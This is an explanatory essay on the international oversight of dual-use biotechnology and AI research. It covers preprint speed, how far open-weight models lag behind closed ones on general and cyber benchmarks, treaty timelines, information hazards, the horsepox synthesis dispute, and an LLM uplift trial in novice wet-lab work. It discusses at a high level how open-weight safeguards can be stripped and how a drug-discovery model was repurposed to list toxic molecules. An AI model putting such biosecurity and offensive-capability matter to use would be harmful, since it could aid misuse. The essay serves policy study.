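# Fast-spreading science and the international oversight of dual-use biotechnology and AI research

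## What dual-use research is and how findings spread

Dual-use research is research that can be used for good but can also be misused to cause serious harm. In 2005, for example, scientists rebuilt the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Until then, the virus had not existed anywhere in working form, according to Revill, Husbands and Bowman's *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018). Rebuilding it let medical researchers study an exceptionally deadly virus, but it also meant that an attacker might, in principle, obtain one. In AI, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help intruders break in. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an expert assessment.

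Governments, funders and scientific academies have argued for more than twenty years about who should oversee such work. Oversight is difficult partly because a finding from one country can be read in most others, but a country's rules usually apply only within its borders.

Dual-use research differs from weapons research in its intent. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which advises governments and laboratories, reserves the term for research with peaceful and beneficial purposes. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against germ weapons, forbids states to develop or keep biological agents of kinds or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. The distinction is harder to draw in biodefence, where scientists study dangerous pathogens to prepare against them. At the Zagreb workshop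 recorded by Revill and colleagues, Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that the treaty gives little clarity about which defensive research is acceptable.

Laboratory accidents differ from misuse because nobody intends them. Biosafety measures keep organisms from infecting staff or escaping, while biosecurity measures keep people from stealing or misusing them. An experiment may need both, and even a perfectly contained one can be dual-use, because others can misuse its published results. The distinction between biosafety and biosecurity does not translate well. The National Academies, the US scientific bodies that published the Zagreb proceedings, list Chinese, French, German, Russian and Spanish among the languages that either have no word for biosecurity or use the same word for both.

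Dual-use research differs from ordinary risky technology, such as cars or pesticides, because much of the hazard lies in what people learn rather than in a product. A regulator can license a product's seller or order a recall, but nobody can take back what people have learned. The term "dual-use" is confusing because export law has long used it for goods and software with both civilian and military applications. Governments now often apply such laws to research as well.

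### Research "of concern"

Much microbiology could help someone do harm, so reviewers need a narrower category than "dual-use". The usual one is dual-use research of concern (DURC), which WHO defines as research that someone could easily turn to harm "with no, or only minor, modification".

The category of dual-use research grew out of the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee under the biologist Gerald Fink. By then, US law controlled who could hold certain pathogens, and genetic engineering rules protected laboratory workers and the surrounding environment. But the committee found that no national or international body had the authority to assess whether a proposed experiment's potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

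To fill that gap, the committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, widen its range of hosts, help it evade detection, or make it usable as a weapon. Existing biosafety committees at some 400 US institutions would review such proposals first. They would let most go ahead and pass the doubtful ones to a national committee and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. For publication, the National Research Council preferred voluntary review by scientists and journals to government control, because it feared that vague categories of "sensitive" information would frighten researchers away from biodefence. It also proposed a standing board where scientists and security officials could meet.

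That proposal led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The worry was that research intended for public health might yield results that make biological weapons more effective, as Shea (2007) explains in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a briefing for the US Congress. The board helped make DURC an official label, as Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) recount in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, and federal policies followed in 2012 and 2014.

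The official definition of DURC was much narrower than the general idea. An experiment counted only if it involved one of fifteen listed agents and toxins and fell into one of seven listed types. The seven types had changed slightly since 2004. Evading detection now shared an entry with drug resistance, and re-creating an extinct agent had its own. A short list is easy to apply, but it leaves out any worrying experiment on an unlisted organism. Participants in Zagreb also pointed out that a university with none of the listed agents might have no review body.

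The term "gain-of-function research", by contrast, covers too much. It means experiments that give an organism, often a virus, a new or stronger property. For example, a bacterium that drug makers have altered to produce human insulin has gained a function, and this is uncontroversial. Gillum and colleagues point out that molecular biologists use the phrase for routine techniques, such as altering a gene to learn what it does. Other people have since applied it to experiments that deliberately make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, and it has become a catch-all that confuses public debate. WHO keeps the broad definition but limits its concern to work that scientists expect to make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

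Some worrying experiments do not add a function in the ordinary sense. The team that rebuilt the 1918 virus restored an old organism without improving it. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the DURC policies in July 2026, nevertheless classifies the re-creation of extinct agents as "dangerous gain-of-function research".

### How a finding travels

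The journal article is the most formal route for spreading findings and, in the National Research Council's judgement, the one with the widest reach. Its methods section is meant to let sceptical colleagues repeat the work, but the same detail lets anyone else repeat it too. Publishing methods so that others can check them can therefore create an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

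Many papers now appear first as preprints, which researchers post publicly before peer review. By the time a journal referee spots a danger in such a paper, the public can already read it. Participants in the Zagreb workshop thought that posting preprints could considerably weaken publishers as a check on dual-use work.

Specialists may know about findings even before a preprint appears. The National Research Council noted that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors may already have discussed much of it with colleagues or presented preliminary results at conferences.

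Much of modern biology relies on shared databases. One public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). AI models are also trained on such data, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) extends the vocabulary of dual-use research of concern (DURC) from experiments to pathogen data.

AI research can spread in a more finished form, because researchers can publish the working product along with the description. That product consists of code and the model's weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned and define how it behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible and that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards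 more easily than a closed model's. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, offers the model as a service, and can cut off a customer who abuses it.

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, attract the most concern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so a model can drop out of the category once newer models surpass it. A frontier model may be open-weight or closed.

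Findings also spread through people. A researcher who takes a job abroad brings tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing that written descriptions do not fully convey. The National Research Council considered it impractical to identify or control knowledgeable people within the United States, and noted that basic training in microbiology was widely available elsewhere.

The newest way findings spread is through AI systems trained on the scientific literature. The idea of forming new hypotheses by connecting existing papers is older than these systems. In 1986, Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, though no publication had linked fish oil to the disease. King concludes that new hypotheses can be implicit in published papers but go unnoticed because no human can read them all. Language models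 can now search that literature, summarise it and propose experiments. Reviewing papers one at a time can miss the risk this creates, because five papers may be harmless individually but harmful together, and none of their editors would have had a reason to object.

### Where someone can step in

The earliest opportunity for oversight is at the funding stage, before the hazardous knowledge exists. The three largest funders of life sciences in the United Kingdom jointly require applicants to consider how others might misuse their work, and the European Union can convene a security committee to examine a proposal. Companies that fund their own research don't go through these checks. Some participants in Zagreb also feared that applicants would treat the questions as a formality and leave them to an assistant.

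Once a project is funded, a committee at the university or institute can ask for a safer design, restrict who works on it or demand tighter security. Israel has required such committees by law since 2008 and puts security experts on them alongside scientists. Because experiments can produce unexpected results, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing research on AI-enabled biology before it begins and reviewing it throughout its life. AI research has adopted some of these practices. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) reports that safety testing is starting to cover the AI systems that scientists use, but that many of the tests do not yet suit systems that carry out research themselves.

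Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the Zagreb workshop that publication is the last chance to catch a problem, and that a problem which gets that far means earlier oversight has failed. Her organisation runs its own journals, employs professional editors and can consult a board with dual-use expertise. Many journals depend on volunteers with little time and no such help. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), there is still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and journals' practices vary.

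Authors and institutions can also publish a result while limiting access to the data or the model behind it. They might describe a dataset openly but give the files only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) favours a spectrum of such arrangements over a choice between full openness and secrecy. These checks protect very little once a careless or dishonest user passes on a copy.

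A biologist also needs physical materials, including organisms, reagents and often custom-made DNA, and the firms that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. Screening has mattered more since 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that locking up existing samples would no longer keep a virus out of reach. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* treats the large computing resources that autonomous AI scientists need as the most robust point of control, because people can easily copy algorithms and data. This control is weaker for a model that is already public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

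### The argument for coordination

The case for international coordination starts from the fact that most of these controls belong to a single country, institution or journal. The National Research Council's Fink committee made this case early, warning that a purely American system of oversight "will ultimately afford little protection if it is not adopted internationally", because the techniques and the people who understand them were already spread around the world. Speed has since become a larger part of the case. WHO names the pace of science, which often outruns regulation, as a key challenge in governing dual-use research. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, describes a similar gap between AI and its safeguards in a statement in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

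The full argument has four premises:

1. Findings become usable abroad sooner than governments can agree on a response.
2. Some findings give would-be misusers something they lacked.
3. Restraint by one team or state does not hold such findings back.
4. Joint arrangements do better than separate ones, at an acceptable cost.

Each premise rules out a different objection. If governments could agree quickly enough, they could wait for a dangerous finding to appear before acting. Fast spread would hardly matter if misusers could learn nothing from the findings. National rules, or one scientist's decision to keep quiet, would be enough if they held a finding back. And a real danger would still not justify a treaty or a pause that failed to reduce it, or that did more harm, through lost medicine and knowledge, than it prevented. Whether the premises hold may well differ between fields, since repeating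 a virology experiment requires a laboratory, materials and trained people, while running a published program requires a computer.

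## How fast findings cross borders and how fast governments respond

The premise that findings become usable abroad sooner than governments can agree on a response is a comparison between two periods. The first is lead time, which runs from when a result appears in one place to when others can use or reproduce it. The second is the time needed for a joint response, which has four steps. Officials must notice that the result exists and could matter, experts must assess what it lets people do, governments must agree on what to do, and they must then put the agreement into force. The last step usually means ratifying the agreement, passing national laws and finding someone to enforce them.

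The premise holds when the four steps together take longer than the lead time. Governments can respond faster by doing some of the work before a finding appears.

### Biology

Preprints let biologists abroad read a result months before a journal publishes it. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, opened in 2013 and had posted about 50,000 papers by 2019, according to *The Story behind the Science*, an insider's history of the server. In 2020 alone, bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv posted 52,736, according to *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*. At about a thousand preprints a week, it is hard for any government office even to notice new findings. Public comments from other readers are little help, since only 7.3% of those preprints received any.

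About two-thirds of bioRxiv preprints eventually reach a journal, after a median of about five and a half months, according to Abdill and Blekhman's *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints*, as cited in *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 review of the research. Estimates for the pandemic vary widely. The review cites a median of two months for bioRxiv preprints on COVID-19 interventions, while *Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints* gives 143 days for the papers in a sample of 400 that came out within a year. A one-year cut-off excludes the slowest papers, which shortens the median. Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, used a method that accounts for preprints not yet published in a journal, and found a median of 178 days across 39,243 preprints. Only 20% of those had appeared in a journal,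 so a check at the journal stage would have come late for some and missed many others.

These figures measure how much earlier a preprint appears than the journal version, which is not quite the same as lead time. There is some evidence that a government agency passed on findings before journals had published them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a regular digest of pandemic research, and *Publication and Impact of Preprints Included in the First 100 Editions* reports that 14% of the items in those editions were preprints. Those that later reached a journal took a median of 2.3 months to do so.

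How soon a foreign laboratory can use a result depends on the kind of result. A genetic sequence is useful almost at once. Laboratories abroad began designing coronavirus tests within days of Chinese scientists posting the genome in January 2020. A technique takes longer. Researchers described the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 working in a test tube in June 2012, and other teams reported editing human cells with it in January 2013, though some of them had started before the first paper appeared. The evidence that findings spread quickly is stronger for sequences and data than for experiments that require practised skill, because publication lags are easy to measure from databases but the time a second laboratory needs to repeat difficult bench work is not.

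### AI: how far open-weight models trail

AI has a better measure, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Foreign use can start sooner, because customers abroad may have access to a closed model on the day of its release, under the developer's safeguards, and a rival company may have matched it privately.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months, or 8 points on the index.

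The four-month figure is the average of the lags calculated for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the analysts took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag is the number of days since that date.

The lag estimate depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly". Each score is an estimate, so the analysts refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. If the open-weight model beat the old leader in at least 5% of the refits, they counted it as having caught up. This test is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When the analysts instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the old leader's, the lag rose to six months. A rough cross-check also gives a lag longer than four months. Epoch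 AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gap takes nearly seven months to close.

The October 2025 estimate used the same kind of allowance but was calculated differently, as the time between the open and closed curves at each score. The increase from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap is growing. The lag also changes with each release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another firm's index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because nobody had released a better open-weight model in those 29 days. Chinese open-weight models currently follow American closed models more closely than American open-weight models do. The leading American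 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Benchmarks are the weak point in these comparisons because a developer can train a model on public test questions, or on close imitations, and the score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. One rival analysis in 2026 separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions the testers keep to themselves. It covered 17 benchmarks and set a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. It then measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis estimated the current gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

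The private figure may be somewhat too high. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. But Epoch AI cites Chinese models' poor performance on private benchmarks as a reason its own estimate may be too low, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, has argued that a popular benchmark index did not represent the true frontier. Eight to ten months is probably the better guide for work that resembles no published test.

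In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) take a different view of the trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that in each new era open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 4.8 or 6 months for models that act as agents, depending on which closed model is used as the starting point. The finding rests on only three eras and is sensitive to the analysts' choice of the first model in each. They also admit that they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscores it on their benchmarks.

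All of these figures understate the lead time because they count from a closed model's release, and the developer has usually had the model for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Adding 218 days to a four-month lag gives about eleven months between the capability first existing and an open-weight model matching it. Some models are never released, so no index includes them. Governments benefit from the extra months only if the developer tells them what it has.

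An average over many skills may also be a poor guide to the dangerous ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index restricted to cybersecurity and found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for a closed model from March, and 162 and 165 for two closed models from April. They add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

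The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in its own tests. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack in many steps, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held, since an open-weight model from November did about as well as a closed one from June.

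When the frontier is moving quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Defenders can also use this time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* how their employer, Anthropic, at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months of the model's announcement, Z.ai released an open-weight model with comparable abilities.

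### How AI methods travel without publication

The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about how they build them, but rivals catch up anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, describes several ways this happens. Researchers gossip, and they take their tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. Staff also move in the other direction, so the leading companies learn from their rivals too.

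A company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, a practice loosely called distillation. Ho estimates that only about 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation. The copying company needs only an internet connection and an account, so no employee, document or chip has to cross a border.

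Findings also spread through rediscovery. Even if a developer keeps its method secret, announcing the result shows other laboratories that the effort is worth making and often hints at where to look. Ho compares rediscovery to the four-minute mile, which runners had attempted for years before Roger Bannister managed it in May 1954. John Landy ran a faster one within seven weeks. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

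None of these routes is instant. In Ho's illustration, even a company that knew the full recipe on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and in practice it would also have to experiment to find out what works. Ho doubts that all the routes together make up for the leading companies' advantage in computing power, which he puts at roughly tenfold. This helps explain why the lag persists. Blocking the leaks might not make the lag much longer, though, because followers have skill of their own. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai was founded in 2019 and released the first model in its GLM series in March 2021.

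### The response clock

Rules and treaties take longer to put in place than findings take to spread, with some exceptions. Most of the times below start from a formal proposal or a signing ceremony, so they leave out much of the time already spent noticing and assessing the issue.

| Rule or treaty | From | To | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Draft, April 2023 | In force, August 2023 | 4 months |
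| US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research | Presidential order, May 2025 | Policy, July 2026 | 14 months |
| Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention | Open for signature, April 1972 | In force, March 1975 | 2 years 11 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | Adoption, May 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
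| Chemical Weapons Convention | Open for signature, January 1993 | In force, April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| US policy on dual-use research of concern | National Research Council report, 2004 | First federal policy, 2012 | 8 years |

China's rule shows that a single government can keep pace with AI when it needs no other state's consent. The two American policies show that acting alone does not guarantee speed. Still, every process in the table that required several states to agree took close to three years or longer. The EU AI Act was still being negotiated when OpenAI released ChatGPT, about nineteen months after the Commission's proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text built around specific uses of AI.

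Suppose governments oversaw AI on the timetable of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, whose members meet every year and review the treaty about every five years. If open-weight models took four months to match closed models, they would catch up three times between annual meetings and 15 times between reviews. At the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for cyber capabilities, they would catch up about twice between meetings and nine or ten times between reviews. Even at ten months, the longest of the estimates, they would match the closed models of one annual meeting before the next one opened, and would catch up six times between reviews.

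The calculation shows that delegates would always be discussing a level of AI capability that anyone could already download. It does not show that each lag period brings a new danger, since most of what a better model can do is harmless. Nor does it apply to rules that governments have agreed in advance, such as a set of tests that every new model must pass before release, because these can take effect the day a model is ready. For AI, then, the premise holds for negotiating after the fact, and it supports settling procedures early at least as much as negotiating faster.

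### The Montreal Protocol

The best counterexample comes from atmospheric chemistry, where openly shared science helped governments agree quickly. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Ozone in the upper atmosphere shields living things from ultraviolet light. The three scientists suspected that it was being destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. NASA scientists checked their satellite records and found that the loss covered an area the size of Antarctica. Formal negotiations opened in December 1986, and on 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989.

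The treaty was signed 28 months after the paper was published. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years, so that they could afford to join. Members also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries an economic reason to join.

The 28 months somewhat understate how long the process took, because much of the work came earlier. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, two months before the *Nature* paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to joint research and gave them a framework for later limits. About 150 scientists from several countries then produced a shared assessment of the evidence. Agreement came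 thirteen years after the 1974 warning. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the ozone hole's part in the talks, since scientists had not yet settled what caused it. The discovery probably added urgency to a process that already had a forum, experts and draft aims.

Ozone depletion was also unusually well suited to a treaty. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans already existed. For other uses, DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market, and a company with substitutes to sell has reason to welcome a ban on the old product. A government would have gained no advantage over its rivals by hiding its ozone readings, and any other country with an instrument could have taken the same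 measurements.

Dual-use research differs from the CFC case on each count, though not equally in biology and AI. Many laboratories around the world can work with dangerous pathogens. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so AI is closer to the CFC industry in this respect until a model's weights are openly released, after which any number of people can hold a copy. Only some risky experiments have substitutes, and nobody can offer an AI company a harmless replacement for capability, because capability is what it sells. A company or state that alone holds a powerful model can profit from it or use it against rivals, which gives it a reason to tell others late. Speed also weakens the comparison. At a four-month lag, seven lag periods fit into the 28 months between the ozone paper and the treaty's signing, and nearly eleven fit between the paper and the date the treaty took effect.

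The Montreal Protocol's procedure for changing its own limits is the part that carries over best. Members can vote to tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its list, and the decision binds all of them six months after formal notice, without new ratification. In June 1990, less than eighteen months after the treaty took effect, members used this procedure to turn the promised halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. Adding a new chemical to the list still required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

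## What published knowledge lets other people do

How fast a finding spreads matters only if it gives people who would misuse it something they lacked. The usual terms for discussing such information hazards come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines them to include true information that has not yet spread but might.

Three of Bostrom's categories matter most for dual-use research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone. A capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb, for example, may be able to work out the rest. Showing that something is possible can also help others do it, as it did when AI companies rediscovered their rivals' methods. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to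 an especially potent possibility, even one already in print. Because there are so many ways to do harm, an attacker who learns which ones worry experts has fewer to search through.

Each hazard needs different precautions. Removing a method from a paper, or leaving virus genomes out of an AI model's training data, deals only with the data hazard. The paper's abstract still reveals the idea. The attention hazard is even harder to manage, because an adversary who notices that something is being concealed may conclude that it is worth having.

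An idea alone can be dangerous when someone already has the tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers took a model built for drug discovery and, within hours, had it list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. But a list of molecules is far from a weapon, because someone still has to make them. Bostrom's categories aren't enough to decide whether a particular paper should be published, because he doesn't try to estimate how common or serious such hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

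### The horsepox dispute

All three hazards came up in the argument over horsepox, a virus related to smallpox but not known to cause serious illness in people. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, built the virus using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. They were working with Tonix, an American company that wanted to turn horsepox into a smallpox vaccine. *Science* reported the work in July 2017. In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published the team's paper, which described how they had made the virus and how well it protected vaccinated mice.

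The critics worried about smallpox itself, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus, and most people born since the 1970s have never had the vaccine. The smallpox genome has been public since the 1990s, so biosecurity specialists such as Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby argued that a tested method for building a close relative made restricting access to the samples less of a safeguard. They also doubted that the research had much benefit, because a newer and safer smallpox vaccine already existed.

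Evans and Noyce replied that they had confirmed something virologists had expected since the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, and that governments should accept it and prepare. *PLOS ONE* answered that its committee for dual-use papers had reviewed the manuscript and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The researchers' reply is less convincing about attention than about data. Experts may have expected the result, but a demonstration still shows a would-be imitator that the effort can succeed. But news reports had revealed that demonstration six months before the paper came out, so *PLOS ONE* could withhold only the methods. The critics' own articles explaining what horsepox meant for smallpox probably drew more attention to the possibility than a technical paper about a vaccine would have.

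The two sides also disagreed about how much the methods would help others. A WHO committee that heard about the project in 2016 noted that it had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. But Evans had studied poxviruses for many years, and work that is easy for an experienced laboratory may be very hard for a newcomer.

### The objection from tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that written methods leave out most of what makes an experiment work. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a Soviet institute that designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent samples and extensive protocols to other facilities for production. Staff there could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. The plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan,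 took five years to produce the anthrax weapon, much of it spent adapting the process to local equipment and conditions, and its product still differed from the original.

These professionals had state support and the instructions. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some of the knowledge they lacked is developed and shared by a team. Much of it is lost when the members separate, so neither a paper nor one recruited scientist could supply it all.

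Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, had trouble making biological weapons even though it had thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and several university-trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it sprayed the results around Tokyo several times. Investigators have never confirmed a case of botulism or anthrax from these attacks. The sect's anthrax was a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease, its production was poor, and its spraying equipment worked badly.

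*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the cult's weapons programme from interviews with members, some of whom were on death row, according to NTI, an American security organisation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, blamed the cult's biological failures on a lack of practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). In chemistry, by contrast, a person with the right training could follow a recipe. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, and its attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

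The contrast between sarin and anthrax is informative because the same organisation, with the same money and motives, pursued both, but it is only one case. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek identifies just one other attempt outside government to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. Those letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory. This fits the view that skill matters, but it also shows that somebody with the skill may misuse it. Bleek also found that repeated failure did not dissuade the sect. It might have learned more if the police had not closed in after the underground attack.

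Scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think the objection lumps together skills of very different difficulty. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of school pupils and students compete in genetic engineering each year.

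This is a fair criticism of treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. But students learn with working equipment, reliable supplies and a teacher nearby, while a secret group has to manage without attracting notice. Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses that a biological agent has to survive production, storage and release before it can be used as a weapon, and that each stage requires different expertise. How reassuring this is depends on the agent. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so Aum had to make and spread a large amount. A contagious pathogen could do harm in smaller amounts, so a failed anthrax programme is a weaker guide to the risk from one.

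Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also believe that other analysts overrate tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone, but it is poor evidence about growing living things because the work was chemistry, where Danzig had said that written instructions help most.

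### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

An AI model might provide some of what a written protocol leaves out, since a novice can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this idea, with 153 participants who had minimal experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working without instruction on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced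 them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They therefore could not rule out no effect or a slight disadvantage, but a very large effect looks unlikely for those models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that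 a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

This result leaves unclear why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that people learn manual work better by watching it than by reading about it. But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamines a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 finished the task, or 21% of the 56, which made the manual work of joining the DNA look like the main obstacle.

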